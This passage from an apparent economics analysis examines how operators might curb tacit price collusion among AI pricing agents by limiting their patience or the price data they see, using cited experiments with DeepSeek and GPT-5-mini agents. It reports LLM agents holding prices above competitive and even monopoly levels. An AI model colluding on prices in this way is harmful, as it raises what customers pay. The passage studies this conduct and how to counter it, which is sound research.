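The patience that sustains collusion also sustains honest trade. Suppose a supplier earns 1 from each honest order, or 3 by shipping faulty goods once, after which the buyer never returns. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 3, so δ must be at least 0.67. An operator who lowered δ to 0.38 to stop agents from using grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price would also give the supplier a reason to cheat.

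Help can survive a lower δ when it costs little relative to its benefit. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, the lowest δ at which helping is worthwhile is the cost divided by the benefit, so a δ of 0.2 is enough if help is worth five times its cost. But two sellers in the standard market can hold a price of 1.60 at a δ of only 0.10. To prevent even that, an operator would have to push δ below 0.10 and lose all help worth less than ten times its cost.

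Telling agents when their interaction will end also discourages useful cooperation along with collusion. Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents know when the donation game will end, the only equilibrium is never to help, even when every agent can observe everything. Reasoning models would probably follow that incentive and stop helping.

An operator can replace some of the lost patience with immediate incentives. If the supplier has to leave a deposit of more than 2 and forfeits it for faulty goods, honesty is more profitable than cheating even at a δ of 0. This requires somebody who can check the goods.

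Limiting what agents observe can be more selective than limiting their patience. A marketplace could publish each seller's delivery record but hide sellers' prices from their rivals. Sellers would still have a reason to deliver good products, and the record wouldn't show who had undercut whom.

### What hiding rivals' prices costs

A seller that can't see its rival's price finds it harder to estimate demand. Suppose a seller in the standard market tests prices of 1.47 and 1.57, while its rival switches at random between 1.40 and 1.54. With 1,000 potential customers, the rival's changes move the seller's sales far more than chance does. A seller that sees the rival's price can allow for these changes, so it needs only about one-sixteenth as many test periods to get an equally precise estimate as a seller that doesn't. With only 20 potential customers, chance matters much more than the rival's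 price, and a seller that can't see that price needs only about 1.3 times as many test periods as one that can.

Adjusting more slowly to a rival's price cut costs less. If the rival cuts its price from 1.47 to 1.40, the seller with 20 potential customers would need about 13 periods to be reasonably sure from its own sales that something had changed, but keeping its price at 1.47 in the meantime would cost it only 0.3% of its profit. If the rival cuts to 1.20, not responding would cost about 5% per period, but the seller would soon notice because its sales would fall by almost half.

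This assumes the agent monitors its own sales. In Keppo and colleagues' study, the DeepSeek agent without price data did not respond when its rival undercut it, and it earned about 0.248 per round while its rival earned 0.277.

Hiding data from firms can also hurt customers if the data show what customers want. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Bimpikis and colleagues showing that limits on firms' access to consumer data can harm consumers when firms compete. Rental records are a difficult case because they show both what competing landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay.

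### Who would accept a limit

Keppo and colleagues' prices can be used to estimate what a firm would gain or lose by making its own agent short-sighted. The table shows the firm's own profit per round, calculated from the DeepSeek runs alone with the standard market's demand formula. The figures for mixed pairs come from a single run, in which the patient agent charged 1.653 and the short-sighted one 1.602.

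| The firm's agent | Rival's agent is patient | Rival's agent is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Short-sighted | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A firm earns about 10% more with a patient agent than with a short-sighted one when its rival's agent is patient, and about 19% more when its rival's agent is short-sighted. Firms are therefore unlikely to adopt short-sighted agents voluntarily. An industry agreement would not help either, because both firms earn most when both agents are patient. The table also leaves out any investments that a short-sighted agent would miss.

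Keppo and colleagues suggest that natural differences between firms' horizons could protect markets from collusion. This protection may be unreliable, because a firm with a short-sighted agent would earn more by switching to a patient one. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether firms would deliberately make their pricing systems alike.

With GPT-5-mini, by contrast, a firm facing a patient rival would gain by making its own agent short-sighted, but only because two patient agents overshot the monopoly price. They priced so high that each seller earned only about 0.24. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, both charged about 2.00, which earns each of them roughly 0.33. That price is still above the monopoly level.

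Customers could gain the most from a limit on the agents. Economists measure customers' benefit as the amount they would have been willing to pay above the price. In the DeepSeek data, making both agents short-sighted raises this benefit by 0.29 per potential customer and lowers the sellers' combined profit by 0.21.

A marketplace could impose the limit on customers' behalf, but whether it would benefit depends on how it charges sellers. A marketplace that charges a fixed fee per sale earns about 16% more when both agents are short-sighted, because customers buy more. One that takes a percentage of revenue earns about 6% more when both are patient, unless high prices drive customers to another marketplace.
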